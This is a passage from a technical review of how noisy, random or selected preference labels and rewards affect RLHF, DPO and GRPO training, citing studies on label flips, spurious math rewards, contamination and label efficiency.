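Picking the best of 20 answers kept more of its gain in three of the four settings. In the fourth, the small Qwen reward model was weak even with the original labels. With 40% of the labels flipped, the answers it picked were worse than the SFT model's ordinary answers, so its ranking was evidently wrong by then too.

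### Flips that depend on the answers

Random label flips cancel out because they don't depend on what the answers say, but real labeling mistakes often do. For example, a tired labeler may skim two long answers, or pick the one that merely looks more thorough.

The difference shows up in a simple calculation. People chose the longer answer in about 58% of the HH pairs in one of the length experiments described earlier, so the average score for "longer wins" is $m=0.58-0.42=0.16$. Random flips at a rate of 10% shrink it to $(1-2e)m=0.13$. If all the flips instead fall on pairs that the longer answer had won, the average becomes

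$$m-2e=0.16-0.20=-0.04$$

The labels now favour shorter answers. More labels would only make the model surer of the wrong lesson.

In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compared the two kinds of flip by training Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on HH. They designed the length-dependent flips to make shorter answers look better. The table gives the share of test pairs that the DPO policy ranked correctly.

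| Accuracy of DPO | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| Length-dependent flips | 63.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |

Length-dependent flips at a rate of 10% did more harm than random flips at 40%. Above 10%, the results vary by a few points, which is probably noise because they were already close to chance. A training method designed to tolerate noisy labels did better than DPO at 10% but fell to 44.9% at 40%, worse than guessing.

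This sensitivity may be partly due to how much the policy already relied on length. Random-flip experiments still overstate how much labeler error a developer can tolerate, because errors accumulate in one direction when labelers share a bias.

Label flips that depend on the answers can also make accuracy and win rate diverge much more than random flips do. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) simulated flips whose probability depended on features such as the answers' lengths and how well a language model predicted them. They trained Pythia-1B on two datasets.

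On HH_Golden, a version of HH in which the chosen and rejected answers come from clearly different sources, flipping 10% of the labels lowered DPO's accuracy only from 98.9% to 93.5%, but its win rate over the SFT model fell from 87% to 34%. The policy still distinguished the two kinds of answer but wrote much worse ones itself. Xu, Ye and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which they think is worse when the chosen and rejected answers are so different.

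On UltraFeedback, by contrast, accuracy was 51.9% with 40% of the labels flipped, barely above chance, but the policy still beat the SFT model 64% of the time, compared with 67% with the original labels. With 20% flipped, the win rate was only 56%, and Xu, Ye and colleagues don't explain why it was higher at 40%. A developer therefore can't predict from accuracy alone how well a policy trained on the same labels will perform.

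### Finding the wrong labels

Redundancy also helps researchers find some of the wrong labels, because the rest of the dataset contradicts them. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same HH comparisons in different random orders. For each pair, they averaged how much higher the ten models scored the chosen answer than the rejected one. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning that the models on average preferred the rejected answer despite having trained on the opposite label.

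They then divided the data into ten equal groups by this average and trained a new reward model on each. On held-out pairs, the models trained on the lowest two groups did worse than chance, and those trained on the next two did about as well as chance. The other six groups produced useful models. The top group's model wasn't the best, apparently because its training pairs were so easy that it learned only surface patterns.

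Reversing the labels in the lowest two groups and training again improved performance. Labels that are usually wrong are as informative as labels that are usually right, once someone knows to reverse them. GPT-4's choices matched 16% of the 500 lowest-scoring labels in the validation set, 54% of those with scores near zero, and 96% of the 500 highest-scoring.

"Wrong" here means contrary to the pattern in most of the other labels. Some of the reversed labels may have recorded a minority taste, or a detail that the reward models couldn't detect. Since the researchers also used GPT-4 to clean their validation set, the improvement may partly reflect agreement with GPT-4.

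How many wrong labels can anyone find this way? Luo and colleagues derive a limit. Suppose a detector knows exactly how often people prefer each answer, and a flipped label is as likely as an unflipped one. If the log-odds of people's choice is $d$, the detector's lowest possible error rate is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

where $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, not the flip rate. For a pair on which people agree 75% of the time, this comes to 25%. An honest minority vote looks exactly like a flipped majority vote, so no method can reliably tell them apart from a single label.

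Their own method estimates how reliable each label is and gives suspicious ones less weight. On UltraFeedback, it flagged 30–31% of the flipped labels and 11–13% of the others. Even so, policies trained with it after 10% to 30% of the labels were flipped beat DPO policies trained on the original labels 53–55% of the time. Most of the useful information in the labels must still have been recoverable after the flips.

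It is less clear whether the improvement came from finding the flipped labels. The method also beat DPO on data with no flipped labels, winning 52.8% of comparisons. A rival method that spread its corrections evenly over flipped and unflipped pairs did about as well, averaging 54.0% against 54.1%. Both methods may mostly be preventing DPO from overfitting, or correcting errors already in the GPT-4 labels.

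### Fully random labels as the zero point

A win rate over the SFT model measures the combined effect of the labels and everything else that happened during training. The policy has also seen more text, trained for thousands of extra steps and moved away from its starting point, which might change its answers whatever the labels were.

The better comparison is with a policy trained on the same pairs, for the same number of steps and with the same settings, where a coin toss decides every label. Flipping half the labels at random has the same effect. The difference between the two policies is what the labels contributed:

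$$W_{\mathrm{labels}}-W_{\mathrm{SFT}}=\big(W_{\mathrm{labels}}-W_{\mathrm{random}}\big)+\big(W_{\mathrm{random}}-W_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big)$$

The first term on the right is the contribution of the labels, and the second is the effect of the training procedure without them.

In theory the second term should be zero for DPO. With random labels, the expected loss on a pair whose scores differ by $d$ is $-\tfrac12\log\sigma(d)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-d)$, which is lowest at $d=0$, where the policy equals the SFT model. In practice a finite set of random labels contains accidental patterns, and the policy learns some of them. That is probably why the policies trained on random labels in the T5 experiments won less than half their comparisons with the SFT model. The real labels in those experiments therefore contributed more than a comparison with the SFT model would indicate.

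The second term can also be positive, as in mathematics, where random rewards have sometimes raised models' scores. This is one possible explanation for the odd UltraFeedback result of Xu, Ye and colleagues, in which the policy learned almost nothing about ranking from the labels but still had a 64% win rate. The other is that the flips left intact some pattern that the AI judge favored. A run with fully random labels would help distinguish these explanations, but the study didn't include one.

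The choice of zero point can substantially change the apparent value of a simple prior. Suppose a policy trained on human labels beats the SFT model 60% of the time and one trained on a length rule beats it 55% of the time. With the SFT model as the zero point, at 50%, the length rule recovers 5 of the 10 points gained from human labels, or 50%. If a policy trained on random labels beats the SFT model 45% of the time and is used as the zero point instead, the length rule recovers 10 of 15 points, or 67%. If that policy wins 54% of the time, the length rule recovers 1 of 6 points, or 17%. The SFT model is still the right comparison for deciding whether the training was worth doing.

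Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, used a random control of this kind to separate two effects of preference training. They took questions from Reddit and Stack Exchange with several human-written answers each, and fine-tuned 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on the answers, giving better-liked answers more weight. For a question with $K$ answers, answer $i$ got the weight

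$$q_i=\frac{\exp(\lambda s_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(\lambda s_j)}$$

where $s_i$ is its standardised preference score and $\lambda$ sets how strongly preferences count. At $\lambda=0$ all answers count equally.

Compared with equal weighting, preference weighting made the models better at favouring the preferred answer in unseen pairs, and it lowered the probability they assigned to unseen human answers in general. To find out which effect depended on people's preferences, Yuan and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights among the answers to each question. They did this ten times for each of four combinations of model and dataset.

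All 40 shuffled runs, 10 in each of four settings, lowered the probability of human answers at least as much as the real weights did. That loss therefore came from weighting the answers unequally, regardless of which answers people liked. But the real weights improved the fit to preferences more than any shuffled run did. If the real weights were no better than shuffled ones, they would rank first among the 11 runs in one setting about 9% of the time, and very rarely in all four. The experiment measured probabilities, not the quality of new answers, so it doesn't show how much the preferences would have added to a win rate.

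Repeating the shuffle is important because a single set of random labels can correlate with a feature such as length by chance. With 300 pairs, about three in ten random labellings will prefer the longer answer more than 53% or less than 47% of the time, and training can amplify a correlation that small.

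## Random rewards in reinforcement learning on mathematics

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a policy answers questions that have known solutions, usually in mathematics or programming. A program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, so training needs no preference labels or reward model.

Some models improve a great deal even when the rewards are random. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, for 300 steps with several kinds of reward. They tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, on which it scored 49.4% before training.

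| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer, only on questions where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any final answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Coin-toss rewards recovered 74% of the gain from correct rewards. The length-only reward recovered about the same fraction on WebGPT, but length, unlike a coin toss, depends on the answer. Reward probabilities of 70%, 30% and even 0.1% eventually gave similar gains, while a probability of zero produced no change.

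Shao and colleagues suggest that rewarding wrong answers may help training because many of those answers were close to the right ones, and the model still had to produce a readable final answer to get any reward.

The effect depended on the model family. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little with random or incorrect rewards, and some got worse. OLMo2 clearly improved with correct rewards, however.

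### A low starting point

Part of the gain from random rewards may come from a bad default prompt. When Shao and colleagues replaced that prompt with a paragraph of Latin placeholder text, the untrained model's score rose from 49.4% to 68.8%. Not every placeholder text helped, but two ordinary prompts from other research also raised the score, to 61.6% and 63.2%. Training with random rewards raised it to 70.8%, 2 points above the best prompt, while training with correct rewards raised it to 78.5%.

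Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue in a reply that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, it should at least beat simple prompting, which requires no training. By that standard, random rewards achieved very little here. But the effect of the prompt doesn't explain how training without useful feedback led to the better behaviour.

### Clipping

The training algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question it samples a group of answers, 16 in this case, and gives answer $i$ the advantage

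$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar r$ and $s_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With random rewards, the average advantage of every answer is zero. Even if most of the rewarded answers happen to be correct, so are most of the penalised ones, and the two effects should cancel.

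Shao and colleagues proposed that a safety feature called clipping stops them from cancelling exactly. GRPO uses each batch of answers for several updates. Let $\rho$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. For each token, GRPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function keeps $\rho$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon=0.2$. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, rewards stop pushing it up, but penalties can still push it down. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, only upward pushes remain.

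Clipping treats common and rare tokens differently. A token that starts with a probability of 85% would have to exceed 102% before the upper limit applied, so clipping can only help it recover from a fall. A token that starts at 2% reaches the limit at 2.4%. On average, clipping should therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on MATH-500 contained Python code, which the model wrote as part of its reasoning but couldn't run. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, and the others only 28%. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, that shift would have added about 10 points, roughly half the observed gain. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98% of its answers but was right less often with code (21%) than without it (40%), so writing code more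 often wouldn't help it.

Code can't fully explain the gains. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from answers containing Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the reward for wrong answers still helped about as much on MATH-500.

Without clipping, random rewards gave no gain on average, although results varied widely and some runs did well. Two of the three ways of removing clipping also cut the number of updates to an eighth, so they didn't test the effect of clipping alone. The first version of the paper didn't settle why random rewards could produce gains. The February 2026 revision presents clipping as the explanation and adds that gains from random rewards need not reflect real improvements in capability.

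Chen, Li and colleagues (*Exploration vs Exploitation*, 2025) repeated the experiment with nearly the same settings and got the opposite result. Their runs without clipping often improved, while some with clipping declined. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in this model. They calculate that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and conclude that clipping can't have provided the signal.

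The calculation is weaker evidence than the runs, because a small push in a constant direction accumulates over many steps while random pushes tend to cancel. In a simple random walk, a steady push one seventeenth the size of the random steps produces as much net movement as they do after about 300 steps, which is how long Shao and colleagues trained. But if unclipped runs improve as often as Chen and colleagues found, clipping isn't necessary for the gain.

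Chen and colleagues found that the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over different answers, fell with clipping and rose without it, but accuracy could improve in both cases. Lower entropy makes a model more confident in the answers it already favours, which helps only if those answers are mostly right. When they trained the same model on harder competition problems, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much.

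### Contamination

Qwen2.5-Math-7B may also have seen the test problems during training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, it reproduced none.

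The 2024 and 2025 AIME, competitions for strong high-school students, fit the same pattern. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model completed 20% of the 2024 problems and none of the 2025 ones. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME, but the gains from random and incorrect rewards largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, where correct rewards did clearly better. Each competition has only 30 problems, so small differences mean little.

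Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on expressions with five or ten steps. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, until its typical answer was better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

This is good evidence that random rewards don't teach arithmetic, but it doesn't separate contamination from other explanations. Long calculations with decimal answers differ from MATH-500 problems in many ways, and the model may have had no useful behavior for training to strengthen. Shao and colleagues also report that the model could still solve familiar benchmark problems after they changed the numbers, which it couldn't do by recalling stored answers.

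*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the memorised answers inside the model and identifies layers that it links to a switch from reasoning to memorisation. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model answered it correctly only after training, which assumes part of what the paper tries to explain.

Contamination and clipping are compatible explanations. Wu and colleagues argue that clipping helps random rewards bring out memorised answers, because a model assigns high probability to text it has memorised.

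### Model strength

Chen and colleagues propose instead that random rewards help models that already do well on the training questions. A version of Llama trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, before training became unstable. It also improved with clipping. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained much less, although its training data, too, may have included the test questions.

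These results show that the effect isn't confined to Qwen and that contamination doesn't guarantee it. They leave open whether the effect can occur without contamination, because Chen and colleagues describe both the original Llama and its teacher as contaminated on MATH-500.

Their theoretical argument has a gap. Suppose $n_c$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct. They define the damage from random rewards as the total advantage that correct answers would have received from a perfect checker, minus what they actually receive. They leave out the division by $s_r$, and the average damage is

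$$\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

With 16 answers, this damage is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are, so it is smaller for a stronger model. But the same expression gives the total advantage that a perfect checker would have assigned to the correct answers. Random rewards remove all of that advantage on average, whatever the model's strength, and a stronger model loses less only because it had less to gain. The variance of the damage is also smaller for a stronger model, which could explain why its scores fluctuate less during training, but not why they rise.

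### Random rewards as a probe

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, use random rewards to find out what a model can already nearly do. They first prove that such rewards contain no information about correctness. If $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $C_t$ records whether the answer was correct, $X_t$ is the question and $H_t$ is everything that happened earlier in training, then

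$$I(R_t;C_t\mid H_t,X_t)=0$$

Two training runs with the same coin tosses but different answer keys would be identical at every step, because training never uses the key. Any average gain must therefore come from the starting model, the questions and the training procedure. This proof does not apply if researchers use correct answers to decide when to stop training or which run to keep.

They trained saved checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on newly generated arithmetic word problems. For a checkpoint from early in pretraining (34 billion tokens), neither correct nor random rewards raised accuracy by more than half a percentage point on average. The checkpoint from the end of the main pretraining stage (3.9 trillion tokens) started at 2.5% accuracy. Correct rewards added an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards added 4.3. The model's developers then continued pretraining on more carefully chosen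 text. The checkpoint from 5 billion tokens into this stage started at 13.5%, and random rewards added an average of 26.8 points.

Since the problems were new, memorised answers can't explain that gain. But the gain was uneven across the eight runs. Four ended between 59% and 77.5%, so the other four must, on average, have finished close to where they started. The effect also varied across the twelve checkpoints from this later stage. Average changes ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10. A single run with random rewards is therefore a poor test of a model.

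In another experiment, Mao and colleagues separated the effect of the learner from that of the answers it trains on. They trained the last checkpoint before the change of text and the first one after it on the same stored answers, with the same coin tosses deciding the rewards. The later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on answers from the earlier checkpoint, compared with 0.6 for the earlier checkpoint itself, and 13.7 points on its own answers, compared with 2.9. Luck in which answers earned rewards can't explain the difference, nor can the share of correct answers in the group, on which Chen and colleagues base their argument.

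Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. A model that improves this way hasn't learned mathematics from the training questions. It may have learned to use what it already knew or, as Mao and colleagues acknowledge, only to produce answers more reliably.

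The evidence best supports a broad version of the first explanation, in which random rewards sometimes strengthen useful behaviour the model already has, such as recalling a leaked answer, reasoning in code or following the format. The cause of this strengthening is less clear because the results on clipping conflict. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic checkers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) also consider the question open.

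### What carries over to preference labels

Rewarding correct answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by only 7.7 points more than assigning rewards at random. Studies of preference labels therefore need the random control described in the previous section, preferably on more than one model family. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting results for random and format-only rewards, and testing on problems newer than the model. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

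The size of the effect doesn't carry over to preference training, because a mathematics problem usually has one right answer, which the model may already produce some of the time, whereas people can disagree about which of two good answers is better. GRPO also clips its updates and keeps generating new answers to train on, while ordinary DPO has no clipping and learns from a fixed set of pairs. In the DPO experiments on T5, fully random preference labels left the policy worse than the SFT model.

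RLHF with PPO is more similar to these experiments, since it also generates new answers and clips its updates, but random labels still differ from random rewards. Random rewards are drawn anew each time, even for the same answer, so the policy has no pattern to exploit. A reward model trained on random labels, however, scores a given answer the same way every time. If it happens to give higher scores to answers with exclamation marks, for example, the policy can learn to use them.

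Systematic reward errors can do much more harm than random ones. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, reversing the rewards on a random 40% of questions lowered a Qwen model's final MATH-500 score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python" reduced accuracy on arithmetic tasks from 85.6% to 0.6%. A random control for RLHF should therefore randomise the labels before the reward model trains on them. Replacing the finished reward model with random rewards would test only the last stage of training.

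## How many human labels training needs

If a model still improves after 40% of its labels have been flipped, the dataset probably held more labels than training needed. A more direct test is to train the same model on different numbers of labels and plot performance against the number used. If performance levels off early, the later labels added little, at least for pairs collected that way.

Early RLHF papers, including Ziegler et al., used between a few thousand and tens of thousands of labels. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons and found that each doubling of the data raised their accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. Anthropic's 2022 paper on its helpfulness and harmlessness (HH) data also found that accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

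### Reading a learning curve

If performance grows with the logarithm of the number of labels, going from 1,000 labels to 2,000 helps as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000. With a linear horizontal axis, the curve seems to flatten early, although it never stops rising. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a logarithmic axis, which makes it easier to tell slow growth from a plateau.

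People may still have more to teach the model even when the plateau is real, because labels only capture preferences about ways the two answers differ. If the starting policy writes every answer and always makes the same mistake, more labels won't correct it, but a few labels on answers from an improved policy might.

The KL penalty can also cause a plateau. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat training as picking the best of many candidate answers, whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $p$ the share of all answers that suit a given prompt, and $K$ the KL divergence the policy is allowed from the reference model, the average gain in reward is at most

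$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

$M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The logarithm appears because the best of $n$ draws from a normal distribution is about $s\sqrt{2\ln n}$ above the mean. With $p=0.001$, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the labels from $3.3s$ to $3.9s$. But if $K=4$, the overall limit is $2.8s$ in both cases, and the extra 900,000 labels add nothing because the policy is not allowed to move further.

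In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, curves of this shape explained 97–99% of the variation in the gain. A 70-billion-parameter reward model, not people, judged these comparisons. The limit assumes someone picks the pairs without knowing anything about their rewards, so it doesn't apply to methods that use earlier labels to choose later pairs.

A rising win-rate curve can also be misleading. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on the choices of a weak reward model and used the same model to judge the results. Some policies won more than 90% of comparisons with the SFT model while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points.

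### What the next 10,000 labels are worth

A learning curve can put a value on labels that a developer hasn't bought yet. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, trained a reward model on all of Anthropic's HH and another on a random tenth of it. The first scored 71.1% on RewardBench and the second 68.0%. The full HH collection has about 160,000 comparisons, more than the subsets described earlier, so suppose the tenth had 16,000. If accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of labels $n$, the curve through these two points is

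$$A(n)=68.0+3.1\log_{10}\frac{n}{16{,}000}$$

and the next 10,000 labels add

$$A(n+10{,}000)-A(n)=3.1\log_{10}\Big(1+\frac{10{,}000}{n}\Big)$$

percentage points. For a developer who has 16,000 labels, that is 0.65 points. For one who has 160,000, it is 0.08. If a label costs $5, an invented price, the first developer pays roughly $80,000 per point of accuracy and the second roughly $600,000.

But two data points don't determine the shape of a curve. The curve $72.5-573/\sqrt{n}$ fits them equally well and levels off at 72.5%. By that curve, the next 10,000 labels after 160,000 add 0.04 percentage points instead of 0.08, a difference that hardly matters to a buyer. The next million add 0.9 points instead of 2.7, which might matter. A developer considering a very large purchase therefore needs results at several widely spaced numbers of labels.

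Comparing the model's RewardBench scores before and after the latest batch of labels won't work. RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs, so each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points, ten times the gain the developer is trying to measure. The same error makes the slope of 3.1 quite uncertain.

The random tenth provided 85% of the full dataset's margin over guessing. The other 144,000 labels provided the remaining 15%.

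### Collecting labels while the policy learns

Those figures apply to pairs drawn at random from a finished dataset. Asghari and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, tested how much more a label can teach if the pairs change as the policy improves. They started from an SFT version of Gemma with 9 billion parameters and compared four procedures, each of which collected one choice per prompt on up to 200,000 prompts:

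- Offline RLHF is the standard pipeline, with the SFT model writing all the answers.
- Periodic RLHF stops after every 25,600 choices, trains a new reward model and policy on everything collected so far, and uses the new policy to write the next answers.
- Online RLHF updates both models after every 64 choices.
- Information-directed exploration does the same, but also picks the pairs from which it expects to learn most.

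Online training had a known problem, which is that policies improve for a while and then suddenly get much worse. A lower learning rate delays the collapse but also slows learning. Asghari and colleagues prevented it with a small change they call an affirmative nudge. For each answer $y$ in a pair, the policy's parameters move in the direction

$$\Big(p-\tfrac12+\epsilon\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

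where $p$ is the reward model's probability that this answer beats the other one, and $\epsilon$ is the nudge. If $p=0.7$ and there is no nudge, the better answer gets a weight of $+0.2$ and the worse one $-0.2$. A nudge of 0.01 changes these to $+0.21$ and $-0.19$. It may help because updates on pairs can lower the probability of both answers, and a slight push towards whatever the policy has just written would counteract that. A separate penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own recent versions. Since the average moves too, the policy can travel a long way from the SFT model.

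Picking informative pairs requires a reward model that can estimate its own uncertainty. Asghari and colleagues added 100 small scoring networks on top of one shared language model, which added less than 5% to the parameter count. Each network starts from different random values and is trained on the same choices. The networks' predictions converge where those choices provide enough evidence and still differ elsewhere. For each prompt, the policy generates 16 answers, which make 120 possible pairs, and the procedure requests a choice on the pair for which the networks' predicted probabilities vary most. This criterion is similar to the expected information from one more label, described earlier.

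In one example, the task is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." A choice between the responses in the first pair gives the reward model almost no information about the right answer.

With information-directed exploration, fewer than 20,000 choices produced the same win rate over the SFT model as 200,000 choices with offline RLHF. The online and periodic procedures also did much better than the offline one. A developer with only the offline curve might have concluded that labels add little after the first few tens of thousands. Asghari and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hou and others in which much larger preference datasets brought only insignificant gains. Their own result suggests that such small gains are partly due to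 which pairs were labeled.

However, all of these choices came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, not from people. It scored both answers, converted the scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula and used that probability to draw a choice at random. The same model then computed the win rates on 1,000 new prompts. Asghari and colleagues argue that because the reward model is much larger than the policy, its choices are complex enough to stand in for people's. The simulated choices include random noise, but not the effects of fatigue or differences in taste between raters. A policy that learns the reward model's quirks, such as any bias toward long answers, also gets a higher win rate for them. A tenfold saving in labels is plausible with human raters but untested.

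The paper's best-known figure, a 1,000-fold saving at a million labels, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted each win rate with

$$w(n)=1-0.5\Big(\frac{n}{a}\Big)^{-b}$$

where $n$ is the number of choices and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each procedure. They then calculated that a million choices with their procedure would match a billion offline, which is 5,000 times as many as they collected. The formula assumes that both win rates eventually approach 100%. It also makes the saving grow as a power of $n$, with an exponent one less than the ratio of the two values of $b$. For the saving to grow from 10 times at 20,000 choices to 1,000 times at a million, the ratio has to be about 2.2. If it were 1.8, the saving at a million would be about 230 times. Small errors in the fitted curves therefore change the answer a great deal.

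### Choosing a tenth of the data

Other researchers have tried to find the most useful part of an existing dataset. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, select prompts by how much the answers to them differ in quality. They generate five answers to each prompt, use an existing reward model to estimate the probability that each answer is preferred to each of the others, and compute the variance of these probabilities. The variance is low for "Are you an AI assistant?" because nearly all the answers mean the same thing, and high for "How to hack a computer?" because some answers comply and others refuse.

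They prove that the size of a DPO update for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of the prompt's variance, so prompts with very low variance can't change the policy much. The proof gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't show that high-variance prompts change the policy a lot.

In their main test, Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance. This raised its win rate on AlpacaEval from 24.2% to 37.0%, while training on all the data peaked at 36.5%. The half-point difference is well within the noise for a test of 805 prompts, so a tenth of the labels seem to have worked as well as all of them. GPT-4 produced these labels, although Guo and colleagues call them human.

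That test had no random tenth for comparison, so it can't show whether the variance mattered. Another of their experiments, which did include a random comparison, gives some idea. They split the UltraFeedback prompts in half by variance and used a reward model to choose the preferred responses. Training on the top half gave a win rate of 40.9%, compared with 39.3% for a random half and 38.6% for the bottom half. Selection helped a little, but the bottom half still produced 86% of the top half's gain over the untrained model.

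Qi and colleagues select pairs by difficulty instead. They take a model that has already been through preference training and compute how much higher its DPO score is for the chosen answer than for the rejected one. They keep the tenth of the pairs with the smallest gaps. As the first section explained, DPO gives such pairs the most weight. Unlike Guo and colleagues, they included a random tenth in every test:

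| Dataset and measure | Who chose the winners | Selected tenth | Random tenth | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, AlpacaEval after DPO (Guo and colleagues) | GPT-4 | 37.0% | not tested | 36.5% (peak) |
| UltraFeedback, length-adjusted AlpacaEval after DPO (Qi and colleagues) | GPT-4 | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| SHP, length-adjusted AlpacaEval after DPO (Qi and colleagues) | Reddit voters | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
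| HH, reward model on RewardBench (Qi and colleagues) | Crowdworkers | 70.5% | 68.0% | 71.1% |

The SFT model in the two middle rows won 2.6% of its comparisons. A random tenth of SHP therefore recovered 92% of the gain from the whole dataset, and a random tenth of UltraFeedback recovered 94%. Choosing the pairs carefully helped, but much less than having any tenth at all.

On SHP, the reward model's accuracy rose from 62.8% with the hardest 5% of pairs to 71.1% with the hardest 15%, then fell to 70.1% as Qi and colleagues added the easier ones. By the logarithmic curve fitted to HH above, their selected 16,000 pairs were as useful as about 106,000 random ones. Selecting pairs this way shortened training from 126 minutes to 83 in one test on another dataset, but it doesn't save any labels, because computing the gap requires knowing which answer won.

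The method's success on HH is surprising because the pairs it ranks first include those with negative gaps, where the model scores the rejected answer higher. A similar ranking by Wang, Zheng and colleagues suggested that many such pairs in HH are mislabeled. But their ranking came from models trained on those same labels. A model trained on other data may give a correctly labeled pair a negative gap simply because it has not yet learned that preference.

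### Good pairs for a policy and for a reward model

To save labels, a method has to choose the pairs before anyone compares the answers. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this. For each UltraFeedback prompt, 30 language models write answers. A reward model with many scoring networks, like the one at DeepMind, estimates each answer's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate. A selection rule picks two answers, an AI judge (Qwen 3 235B) labels them, and the reward model learns from the result. These labels therefore aren't human either.

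Two new rules select pairs in which one answer is likely to be much better than the other. Training with DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs gave a higher average score on four tests than training on 60,000 random pairs. With all the prompts, one rule raised the average by 12.7 points, compared with 4.6 for random selection, though much of the difference came from AlpacaEval.

Choosing the most uncertain pair, by contrast, raised the average by only 1.6 points. This rule tended to pick answers from small, erratic models. On the judge's five-point scale, its winners averaged 3.7 and its losers 3.2, compared with 4.8 and 2.0 for the better rule. DPO trains the policy directly on the chosen answers, so they need to be good and clearly better than the rejected ones. DeepMind used uncertain pairs to train a separate reward model, which then guided the policy, and drew both answers in each pair from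 the current policy. These differences may explain why choosing uncertain pairs helped there.

Reward models also needed more data, about 40,000 pairs, and careful selection may not have helped them much. In single runs, the two new selection rules raised RewardBench 2 scores by 31 and 34 points, compared with 28 for random selection. But when Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, both rules averaged gains of only about 28 points. The advantage for DPO remained in the repeated runs.

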